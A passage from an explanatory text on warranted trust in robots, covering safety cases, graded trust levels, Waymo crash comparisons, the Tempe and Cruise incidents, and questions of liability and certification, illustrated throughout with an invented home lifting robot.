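ISO 10218 also doesn't cover the bedroom robot. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the first part of the standard excludes medical and healthcare robots, consumer products for the home, and equipment for lifting people. ISO 13482, a separate standard for personal care robots first published in 2014, is a closer fit. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* also found no standard for the pinching and crushing hazards of hands with several fingers. A manufacturer of a lifting robot can still use the measuring methods of ISO 10218, but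 buyers would have reason to ask questions if an advertisement for the robot cited the standard.

### Building and attacking a safety case

No single method here covers all the ways the robot could hurt someone, so engineers combine methods in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Chance and colleagues mention two guides to writing one, UL 4600 for fully automated vehicles and AMLAS for components that use machine learning. Yang and colleagues want the safety case's main claim to name the software version, the task, the equipment and the *operating domain*, the range of places, people, tasks and conditions for which engineers designed and tested the robot.

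A short safety case for the lifting robot might claim that, with software version 4.2, in this bedroom and for this user, the robot seriously harms someone in fewer than 1 lift in 1,000. Four smaller claims support this one.

| Supporting claim | Evidence (invented) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does not drop her | 3,000 clean transfers of a dummy, with 30 blankets | The dummy behaves enough like her |
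| Its arms do not strike anyone too hard | Proof of the monitor, and forces measured at 12 points, including against the bed rail | Cameras locate people to within 5 cm, and nobody moves faster than 1.6 metres per second |
| After a fault it holds her, then lowers her | 200 deliberate faults, such as a dead camera or a power cut, without harm | The battery has enough charge |
| The evidence stays current | The agency tests the arms monthly and blocks updates until someone has repeated the trials | The agency does what it promised |

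A critic can challenge this on three points. The 200 faults show only that fewer than about 1.5% of faults end badly, and only for the kinds that engineers caused on purpose. The grandson exceeds the assumed speed whenever he runs. The woman sometimes grabs the bedpost, which the dummy never does.

The first two claims also both depend on the cameras, so they are not independent. Talcum powder on a lens could make the robot misjudge the woman's position and miss Ruth's arm during the same lift. Multiplying the two small probabilities would then give a figure that is much too low. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that safety cases should not pool evidence without considering common causes of failure.

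The most damaging attack is to name a danger missing from the table. For example, a fault might stop the robot beside the bed, where it would block the only way out during a fire. No amount of evidence for the four claims would answer that objection, because none of them covers that danger.

The manufacturer can answer some of these objections with more evidence and others by narrowing its claim. It could fit a sensor that prevents a lift from starting while the door is open, and add to the contract that children stay out until the woman is in her chair. The claim would then cover fewer situations and have better support. Here the safety case is more useful than a pass on a test, because each weak assumption identifies something to test or change.

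People writing a safety case can also end up confirming what everyone already believes. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case should have caught the danger. He blamed, among other things, a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some thirty years. Criticism of a safety case is therefore most useful when it comes from someone who wants to find mistakes.

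### Graded levels of trustworthiness

Yang and colleagues propose six levels for how strong a claim the evidence supports. The last column of this table applies them to the bedroom with invented examples.

| Level | What the evidence supports | For the lifting robot |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No claim about use in the real world | A promotional video of one good lift |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within physical limits, under constant human supervision | Ruth stands by and watches a fixed sequence of movements |
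| T2 | Selected skills with monitoring, and a person ready to step in | The robot chooses where to put its arms, with Ruth beside the bed |
| T3 | A complete task in tested conditions, with the robot noticing when conditions change and, if necessary, asking for help in time | The robot does the whole lift and calls Ruth from the kitchen if it is unsure |
| T4 | Several tasks in a tested domain, handling foreseeable failures without immediate human help | A camera fails in mid-lift and the robot lowers the woman safely, with nobody else in the house |
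| T5 | A claim that people keep valid while software, users and places change | The manufacturer retests after each change and withdraws permission when the evidence runs out |

Each level applies to a particular combination of robot, software, task, place, supervision and evidence. The same robot could be at T3 for lifting a particular woman from a particular bed and at T0 for lifting her from the floor. Yang and colleagues assess capability, safety, engineering safeguards, evidence and management during use. The weakest safety-critical factor limits the level, so high capability cannot make up for having no plan for updates. A robot can also lose a level, for example after an unexplained accident.

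This fits warranted trust better than a permanent label does, because the level should fall when the grounds for it weaken. The proposal's weakness is that it sets no numerical thresholds. Yang and colleagues leave those to later standards for each field and say that the levels are not a certification scheme. Until those thresholds exist, two honest assessors could look at the same 3,000 transfers and assign the robot different levels.

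Even without numbers, the levels show that a robot can be safe enough on weekdays but not on Sundays. At T2 and T3, safety may depend on a person who can help in time. Ruth is that person on weekdays, but nobody is there on Sundays, so the woman then needs a robot at T4, even though the bed, the armchair and the software are the same. If the evidence reaches only T3, she should not use the robot on a Sunday unless somebody, perhaps a neighbour with a key, has agreed to be nearby and reachable.

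## Operating records and accident investigations

A robot's service record covers situations that its testers never thought of, such as a child running into the room. The record can also grow very fast. The test rig took ten months to complete 219,000 lifts, while ten thousand robots lifting twice a day would do as many in eleven days. However, nobody controls the conditions, and outsiders learn of a failure only if somebody reports it.

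Driverless taxis are a good case for judging how useful operating records are. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles on American roads. Waymo also publishes how far its cars have driven, so anyone can calculate their crash rate.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark it built from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas. The benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's taxis drive most. Waymo also raised the human injury figure because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

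The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance at the benchmark rate. The figures in the first three rows are derived from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes, and the other five rows cover types of injury crash.

| Crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
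| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hit another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 |

These figures include every crash in which something touched a moving Waymo car, whoever was at fault. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and other drivers seem to have caused most of those. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied the federal reports from all companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car ran into the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into it, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

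Waymo did this analysis itself. Its researchers published an earlier version, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*), and the company offers its data for others to check. Still, Waymo chose the benchmark and profits from the result, so an outside count would be better evidence than another update from the company.

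### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund, made such a count. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records for 2021 to 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes, or happened while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or possibly for only 159.

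To account for crashes that human drivers don't report, Waymo added an estimate of them to the human count, while the institute removed the Waymo crashes that a human driver would not have reported. The institute's method left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%.

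Breaking the data down by city or crash type leaves few crashes to compare. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that was based on only three crashes, and the margin of error runs from 62% lower to well over three times as high. In Waymo's later and larger count, 9 cyclists were injured, compared with the 65 its benchmark predicts. This suggests that the true rate is lower, though that depends on the benchmark.

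The institute's method relies on descriptions written by the companies, which Jang found to be incomplete. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to the descriptions. Among crashes that the federal form records as causing an injury, the model missed 7.5% because the description never mentioned one. For crashes where the form names a police agency, the figure was 46%. The descriptions also affected which vehicle seemed to have struck the other. In 26 crashes where the points of contact showed that the driverless car struck the other vehicle, the model agreed only 7 times. Teoh and colleagues used human readers, required two of them to agree, and counted every airbag deployment that the form recorded, but their count of 64 may still be somewhat low.

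### Choosing the human driver

In San Francisco, the human crash rate used as a benchmark for robot taxis differs widely between studies. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, so most of the difference must come from something else, probably the choice of streets. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo concentrated on the streets where its taxis drive.

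Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark but 47% below the institute's. Waymo's rate and the institute's benchmark cover different years, and Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that the institute would have ignored, so 47% probably understates the difference. Even by the institute's benchmark, the cars have about half as many injury crashes as people do. The claim that the cars crash less deserves much more confidence than an exact claim such as "82% fewer".

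Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection: critics think the comparison mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works, because Waymo's cars are newer and have more sensors than the average car on the road. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly answers them. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving the latest generation of cars. People driving the newest cars therefore had roughly a fifth fewer claims than human drivers in general, which is far too small a difference to explain Waymo's advantage. However, the insurer Swiss Re did that study together with Waymo.

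Waymo and the institute also include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers in their human comparisons. Teoh and colleagues consider this a legitimate comparison with how people actually drive, rather than how well they can drive, but add that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and an ordinary one would rather know how sober professional drivers do, just as the woman on a weekday would compare the robot with Ruth, her actual alternative, and not with an average member of the public. Waymo says there are no public data to calculate how sober professional drivers do.

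Empty cars also complicate the comparison. A human-driven car always has someone inside who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's count were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the car had passengers. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%.

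Including miles driven with nobody aboard makes sense when measuring risk to the public, since a collision with an empty car can still hurt people in the other car. The resulting average is less useful to a passenger, because her own risk per mile is higher, and nobody publishes the mileage of occupied cars separately.

### Deaths and lesser injuries

In 2016, before any company had a record of this size, Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, quotes Kalra and Paddock's result that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. This is the rule of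 three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million gives 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo's fleet passed that distance in early July 2026, when it was driving over 4 million miles a week. But the calculation applies to miles driven without a death, and Waymo's comparison doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

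Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would have included about six fatal crashes. Waymo counted three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless some police reports were missing when it made its count. If Waymo's cars had fatal crashes at the same rate as human drivers, the chance of three or fewer would be about 15%, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 400, so the conclusion depends on how many of the three were fatal. Six may also be too high a benchmark, because Waymo's taxis spend much of their time on slow streets.

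Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20% reduction in deaths would take 5 billion miles, or about 24 years at Waymo's present pace. The paper criticizes such estimates for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes to count. If driverless cars reduce deaths anywhere near as much as they seem to reduce serious injuries, the difference will become clear much sooner.

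Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the number of deaths. Chance could shift Waymo's count of 183 injury crashes by about 15% either way, which is small compared with the gap between its cars and human drivers. More miles will help with deaths, but they won't remove the remaining doubt about injuries, which is about the benchmark.

### Tempe, 2018

Statistics like these cannot show why a particular crash happened. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

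The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and a safety driver sat at the wheel to step in if the software failed. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles an hour. The road was dry and had street lighting, but there was no crosswalk where Herzberg crossed. A test of her blood later found drugs that can impair judgement.

The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. It tracked her the whole time but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted where she was going. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account, explains that the software reset its tracking each time it reclassified her, so it didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to swerve around her, having classified her as a stationary object, but it dropped the plan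 when it reclassified her as a moving bicycle.

By then a collision was imminent, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in that situation but to rely on the safety driver. According to the NTSB, she had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Fortune (2019) reports that she had been watching a video.

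The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which might have helped, but Uber kept both turned off while its software was driving. Less than five months earlier, Fortune reports, Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The division had no formal safety plan.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road, and that she would probably have had time to avoid it or lessen the impact if she had been attentive. But it described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also blamed Uber for failing to plan for this and overseeing its drivers poorly, and Arizona for insufficient oversight of the testing.

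The software relied on the driver to handle emergencies and the driver relied on the software to watch the road, but both were less reliable than they seemed. Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which would have depended on neither. Ruth standing by the bed would be the same kind of safeguard as the safety driver. By the three-hundredth uneventful morning she is likely to be looking at her phone too, so a safety case that counts on her needs evidence that she will still be watching, as well as evidence that she could stop the robot if she were.

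The crash also shows why a test has to measure the right thing. The software would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected the pedestrian in time. Uber later told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That was a good reason to trust the new version in a replay of this crash, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual cases, such as somebody pushing a wheelchair.

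### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Teoh and colleagues say this likely injured her further.

Pulling out of traffic after a collision is usually right, and a human driver might do the same after a minor bump. But the taxi had no safety driver, so nobody aboard could get out and look, or hear her. The lifting robot has a similar rule that makes it lower the woman to the nearer seat after a fault. If the grandson had crawled onto that seat, the manoeuvre that engineers added for safety would hurt him.

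California's Department of Motor Vehicles met Cruise the day after the crash. On 24 October it suspended the company's permits, stating that the video Cruise had shown ended when the car first stopped, and that the department had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that its staff had tried to play the whole recording to officials over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. NHTSA announced in 2024 that Cruise had failed to report the crash fully. Cruise stopped all driverless operations in the month of the crash. Teoh and colleagues count this crash and the one in Tempe as the two that were each enough to shut down a company's programme.

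The car had recorded the information, but officials lacked it because of what people at Cruise chose to say and leave out. Anyone relying on the company's first reports would have thought the taxi was merely unlucky and trusted it more than it deserved. Crash rates are reliable only if the people who file the reports are honest, so trust in the robot here depends on trust between people, which can be betrayed.

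The problem would have been hard to catch in the statistics. The institute counted 41 crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars that a reasonable person might have reported, 38 of them in 2023, but Cruise didn't publish enough mileage for outsiders to calculate a rate. A single dragging also wouldn't stand out in a table of injuries.

### What the counts leave out

Crash totals miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. The Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses in Austin would have added nothing to the company's totals if they hit nobody. Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing hit its car, even when someone alleges that the car contributed. Waymo's reason is fair, since police records don't list vehicles that weren't hit, and counting these crashes only for Waymo would distort the comparison. But this means that if a Waymo taxi stops suddenly and two other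 cars collide while avoiding it, neither driver's injuries count.

Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that company dashboards can serve as public relations that play down rare cases and minor incidents. In a message to other engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he names risk transfer and negligent driving among the things a net failure rate misses. Risk transfer means that a technology makes people safer on average by moving danger from one group to another. If robots halved road deaths overall but killed more pedestrians, the average would not show the increase in pedestrian deaths.

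Waymo's figures don't suggest that this has happened to pedestrians as a group. Crashes involving pedestrians make up about 4% of its injury crashes, compared with 9% in the human benchmark. But the figures don't separately count children, wheelchair users or people pushing bicycles at night, and a raised risk takes longer to detect in a smaller group.

Incident counts mean little without the amount of use behind them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tried to calculate a rate from a database of reported incidents and got 1.67 per million autonomous miles, close to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The paper warns against comparing the two. The incidents came from several places but the miles only from California, and the database includes near misses that no driver would report. The human figure also counts each crash once, while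 a fleet's figure counts each of its own cars involved. Since the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, this makes a fleet look worse than it is.

The reporting rules also change. Since June 2025, NHTSA has asked for reports on fewer minor crashes, which makes its data easier to compare with police records but harder to compare with its earlier data. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage every month for each city. David Harkey, the institute's president, told reporters that the current system isn't good enough for monitoring a large expansion.

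### New software and new cities

Waymo's comparison pools every software version since its driverless service began. The company argues that separating the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that researchers have always pooled versions when studying features such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the technology has prevented injuries so far, but a passenger today wants to know how safe the current version is.

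Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between its last two reports, which at their usual rate means about 34 injury crashes. If an update doubled that rate, there would be about 67, and anyone looking at that period alone would notice. But the pooled figure would fall only from 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers to 79%. For serious injuries, even the separate figures wouldn't reveal a doubling, because the expected number of crashes would rise only from about half a crash to about one.

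Trust that follows the published percentage would hardly change if the cars became twice as dangerous for three months, so by the causal test it is only weakly warranted. Trust that followed a separate figure for each period would be better warranted. NHTSA's recalls respond even faster, since they can start from a single incident. Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether a new version is safe, and doesn't claim that its record shows this. It uses the record afterwards to check whether its methods worked.

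New places raise the same difficulty. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges from 65% below its human benchmark in Los Angeles to 90% below in San Francisco, mainly because human drivers crash much more often in San Francisco. Its own rate also varies, from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The company operates in more than ten cities, Infobae reports, but its comparison covers five, none of which gets much snow. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it gave no evidence about safety in the freeway construction zones that led to this year's recalls. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

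### Robots that touch people

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the FDA, the American medical regulator, received from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, and about three-quarters of the reports concerned malfunctions. Because the number of operations was also available, the researchers could estimate a rate of about 83 deaths and injuries per 100,000 procedures.

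That rate is much less reliable than Waymo's. A report of a death doesn't establish that the robot caused it, and hospitals don't report everything. The rate was about twice as high for heart, chest, head and neck operations as for gynaecology and urology, but the difference may be due more to the operations than to the machines. A surgeon also controls such a robot throughout, so the figures cover a surgeon and a robot working together and are weak evidence about a robot that chooses its own movements.

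Factories and warehouses are harder to assess. Layne (2023), in *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States*, found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, most of them involving stationary robots that struck someone. That record could be very good or poor, depending on whether millions of people or only a few thousand worked within reach of those robots. Death records don't include the hours people spent there, so they can't be used on their own to calculate a fatality rate.

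Injuries caused by care robots and humanoids in homes would be hard even to count. Police attend serious road crashes, and a taxi company is likely to notice damage to its cars, but nobody outside the house sees an old woman's bruise. She may not mention it because she bruises easily or is afraid of losing the robot, and a relative or carer may not have been in the room when it happened. A robot can log every lift it makes, so the manufacturer would know exactly how many lifts there were but have little idea how many people were injured. If it advertised one reported injury in 400,000 lifts, that could mean that the robot is very safe or that many injuries went unreported.

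The agency could get a better figure by having a nurse examine a random sample of users every month and record any marks, whether or not anyone has complained. The nurse would also need to examine some people whom carers lift by hand, since they get bruises too. A few hundred visits would be too few to learn much about broken hips, which are rare, but enough to show how many bruises the helpline misses.

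## Responsibility, certification and redress

The woman can't measure for herself how hard the robot's arms press or how often it bruises people in other homes. Almost everything she knows about its safety comes from the care agency, an inspector or the manufacturer, who would also have to answer for an injury. Some philosophers think that these parties, more than anything about the machine, could justify trusting a robot whose inner workings nobody can see.

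### Trusting the arrangement around the robot

According to von Eschenbach, trusting someone with a task requires good reason to believe that they are competent and will act on our behalf. He imagines an investor who cares about climate change and whose broker earns him a good return from coal power plants. The return shows that the broker is competent, but the investor can still feel betrayed because she knew what mattered to him and ignored it. So we need some insight into how and why someone does a job to judge whether they will act on our behalf.

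Opaque systems don't offer that insight. Tools that explain neural networks help a little, but von Eschenbach thinks many users can't interpret the tools either and have to accept an expert's word. In his hospital example, a patient trusts a doctor's judgement about a diagnostic program, the doctor trusts a technician's, and the technician can follow the explanations. He concludes that we should ask whether the whole arrangement deserves trust, including the people who make, run and inspect the machine.

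This accounts for failures that no test of the robot would find. If the agency sets the robot to its top speed so that Ruth can fit in another client, every lift might stay within the safety limits while the woman feels like a parcel. The robot would be reliable, but the agency's priorities would be at fault.

The argument is weaker where it assumes that everyone involved shares a goal. Von Eschenbach says that doctors, hospital administrators and insurers all want to treat disease efficiently and effectively. The agency wants to get the woman out of bed, but it also saves a wage if the robot replaces a second carer, and the manufacturer wants to sell robots.

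Warnings can also get lost on their way to the patient. Suppose an engineer finds a fault and tells his manager, who tells the agency, which tells Ruth, who tells the woman. If each of them passes the warning on nine times in ten, it reaches the woman about 66% of the time. She would not hear about roughly a third of the known faults, so her trust could not respond to them.

Von Eschenbach also argues that people may use opaque AI for high-stakes decisions if they are justified in trusting the arrangement around it, because the AI is then only one part of what makes the decision. That is true while Ruth is in the room, but on a Sunday the robot alone decides how to hold the woman, and the rest of the arrangement can only have influenced that decision beforehand.

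Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López (2025), in *Trusting the (un)trustworthy*, apply a similar idea to care robots. They distinguish rational, motivational and intimate trust, and argue that robots can deserve rational trust and a thin kind of motivational trust. Robots can't have the intimate relationships that some care requires, especially care for highly dependent people. Other care doesn't require them, so they propose judging teams of humans and robots rather than the robot alone.

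In the woman's case, Ruth's visits are therefore part of what makes the robot acceptable. If the agency cut them because the lifts were going well, the robot would work as before, but the woman would lose the person who washes her and notices when she is low. The claim about motivational trust is also easier to accept for the team than for the robot, since only Ruth has motives.

Whoever supplies a robot also influences how people see it. *The social triad model* proposes that a robot's trustworthiness may depend on the user's relationship with the person or organisation that deploys it, illustrating this with a focus group on care robots. This influence is reasonable only where the organisation's conduct affects the robot. An agency that has always replaced worn slings promptly will probably look after the robot's bearings too, but friendly gestures such as Christmas cards are not evidence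 of good maintenance.

### Explanation and recourse

The computer scientist Michael Winikoff argues in *How to make robots that we can trust*, an article in The Conversation, that people need autonomous systems to work well, explain their decisions and, in some fields, take account of human values. For example, if someone with dementia wants to go for a walk alone, a care system might tell a relative rather than simply lock or open the door.

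Winikoff adds that people need recourse, meaning some way to get compensation if a system harms them. He considers this necessary because no system is perfect, and recourse lets people trust an imperfect one. He offers these requirements as educated guesses, because nobody had yet tested them experimentally.

Recourse plausibly makes some risks reasonable to accept, even if it has no effect on how safe the robot is. But it can't be necessary for trust, because people trust friends with secrets even though no court would compensate them if the friends gossiped.

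Winikoff worries that going to court would often pit one injured person against a multinational, and suggests a form of insurance, perhaps modelled on New Zealand's accident scheme. That scheme pays people injured in accidents regardless of fault, and in return they mostly give up the right to sue for compensation. The woman would get help with her broken wrist without having to prove anything about software. But she could not sue the manufacturer, so it would have less reason to fix the fault unless the scheme charged it for the injuries its robots caused.

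### When nobody seems responsible

A claim against the manufacturer depends on the manufacturer being responsible, which some philosophers doubt when the machine can learn. In 2004 Andreas Matthias used the term *responsibility gap* for cases where it would be unfair to hold any person responsible for a harm, because a machine acted in a way nobody controlled or foresaw.

Take a version of the wrist accident in which nobody was careless. The manufacturer retrained the controller, tested it on 3,000 transfers and sent out the update. The next morning, low winter sun shone through the curtains, the controller misjudged where the woman's weight lay, and the left arm dipped. The argument for a gap goes like this:

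1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The engineers chose the training method and the data, but the training program set the numbers in the controller. No engineer decided how the robot should respond to low sun, and none could have worked it out from the numbers.
3. Ruth and the woman knew even less about the controller.
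4. The robot can't deserve blame, because it has no understanding of what it did.
5. So it would be unfair to blame anyone.

In 2017 the European Parliament called ordinary liability rules inadequate for robots that learn from their own experience and behave in unforeseeable ways (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 to fill such gaps but withdrew it in 2025.

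People who deny the gap usually dispute step 1. Someone who drives on bald tyres can't foresee which bend he will skid on, but we blame him anyway, because he knew he might skid. The engineers likewise knew that the controller would meet conditions they hadn't tested, and they chose to release it. They are responsible for taking that risk with other people's bodies, though not for planning this particular dip. Daniel Tigard, a philosopher who rejects the gap, also points out that holding people responsible involves more than blame. It can mean asking them to answer for what happened, which the engineers can do.

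If engineers tested a robot as well as anyone could ask, perhaps nobody deserves blame for a harm it causes. The same is true when a patient dies of an allergy that no doctor could have known about, and people don't generally think medicine has a special responsibility gap. Robots probably differ in how often such harms might happen, and in how easily a company could claim that a harm caused by its own carelessness was one of them.

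*Strict liability* avoids the problem by removing step 1 as a condition of payment. The manufacturer pays if its product was defective and the defect caused the injury, whether or not anybody was careless. Injured people can then be compensated without a decision about who, if anyone, deserves blame.

Someone can also accept responsibility before an accident. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior officer could agree in advance to be responsible for whatever a military robot did, even without any other causal connection to its acts. A director of the robot company could similarly sign for each software version. Her signature wouldn't make her guilty of something she couldn't have prevented, and a cynical company might hire somebody to take the blame. But signing would oblige her to investigate, explain and put things right. A director who expects to face an injured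 woman is also more likely to ask how many blankets the engineers tested.

### What compensation does to trust

Institutions can give people evidence about a robot, for example by having an independent inspector examine it. After an injury, they can also make the manufacturer pay and get the money to the injured person. Only some of this affects whether trust in the robot is warranted.

Compensation alone does not make the robot safer, because the robot is just as likely to drop the woman whether or not someone will pay her afterwards. But with compensation, the robot doesn't have to be as safe for her to use it reasonably. In the earlier calculation, a fall was 999 times as bad as a good transfer was good. If money could make up for 400 of those units, for instance by paying for a night carer while she recovers, the loss would shrink to 599. Coleman's rule would then accept any robot that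 fails less than once in 600 lifts, instead of once in 1,000.

Liability can also make the robot safer by giving the manufacturer a reason to improve it. Suppose 10,000 robots each lift someone twice a day, or 7.3 million lifts a year, and one lift in 73,000 ends in a serious fall. That is 100 falls a year. If each costs the manufacturer €50,000, it loses €5 million a year, and a repair costing €2 million a year pays for itself. If only one injured person in ten wins a claim, the falls cost the manufacturer €500,000 a year and the repair no longer saves it money. Rules about who has to prove what can therefore affect how often people fall.

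Knowing that a manufacturer is liable gives a person only indirect grounds for trust in its robots. She has to believe that claims succeed often enough to hurt the company, that its managers notice, and that its engineers can address the causes. An inspector's measurements don't depend on any of these things.

A company's promise to pay for accidents can be evidence that its robot is safe, if the promise is voluntary. Suppose the manufacturer offers €50,000 to anyone its robot drops, with no questions asked. At 100 falls a year, the offer costs €5 million. If the robot dropped people once in 1,000 lifts, there would be 7,300 falls a year and the offer would cost €365 million, so a company that knew its robot was that bad would be unlikely to make it. Warranted trust requires evidence like this, which would probably not exist if the robot were much worse. However, a company close to bankruptcy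 could make the offer even if its robot were unsafe. A legal duty to pay isn't evidence of this kind, because it applies to good and bad manufacturers alike.

### What a certificate is worth

A certificate is useful only if the certifier would refuse it to a dangerous robot. Suppose one in five new models is dangerous, and a certifier passes every safe model and catches 90% of the dangerous ones. Of 100 models, it certifies 80 safe ones and 2 dangerous ones, so a certified robot has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous instead of 20%. If the certifier catches only half of the dangerous models, the chance is 11%. If it passes every model, the chance stays at 20% and the certificate is useless, even though it looks the same.

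There is reason to worry about certification in Europe, because manufacturers choose and pay the certifiers who check their products. A certifier that refuses too often may lose customers to one that doesn't. Even an honest certifier may see only what the manufacturer shows it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while holding a certificate from the German body TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and the company's staff hid the evidence. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010 after surgeons noticed unusually many ruptured implants. TÜV Rheinland said the company had deceived it, but a French appeal court later found it negligent.

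The woman's daughter could ask how often a certifier refuses certification, whether it makes unannounced inspections, and whether it tested the robot or only read the manufacturer's file. A certifier that has never refused anything should worry her, though frequent refusals don't prove that a certifier is good.

Many machines are never checked by an outside certifier. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027; until then, the 2006 directive governs new machines. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), a Northern Ireland document that includes the British government's account of the new rules, explains that only machines on a special list can require a check by an outside body. For one part of the list, the check is always compulsory. For the other, manufacturers may assess their own machines if they follow an official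 European standard that covers the relevant requirements.

The compulsory part includes safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Whether it covers the bedroom robot depends on the robot's design. Because a hand-written monitor checks the learned controller's movements, the manufacturer could argue that no learned part ensures safety. If the monitor uses a neural network to locate the woman's arms, that network seems to perform a safety function and should need an outside check. Lawyers could also dispute whether a network that stopped learning before it left the factory is "self-evolving". The robot lifts people, but the list covers such machines only where someone could fall more than three metres. The robot might also count as a medical device, in which case separate rules would apply.

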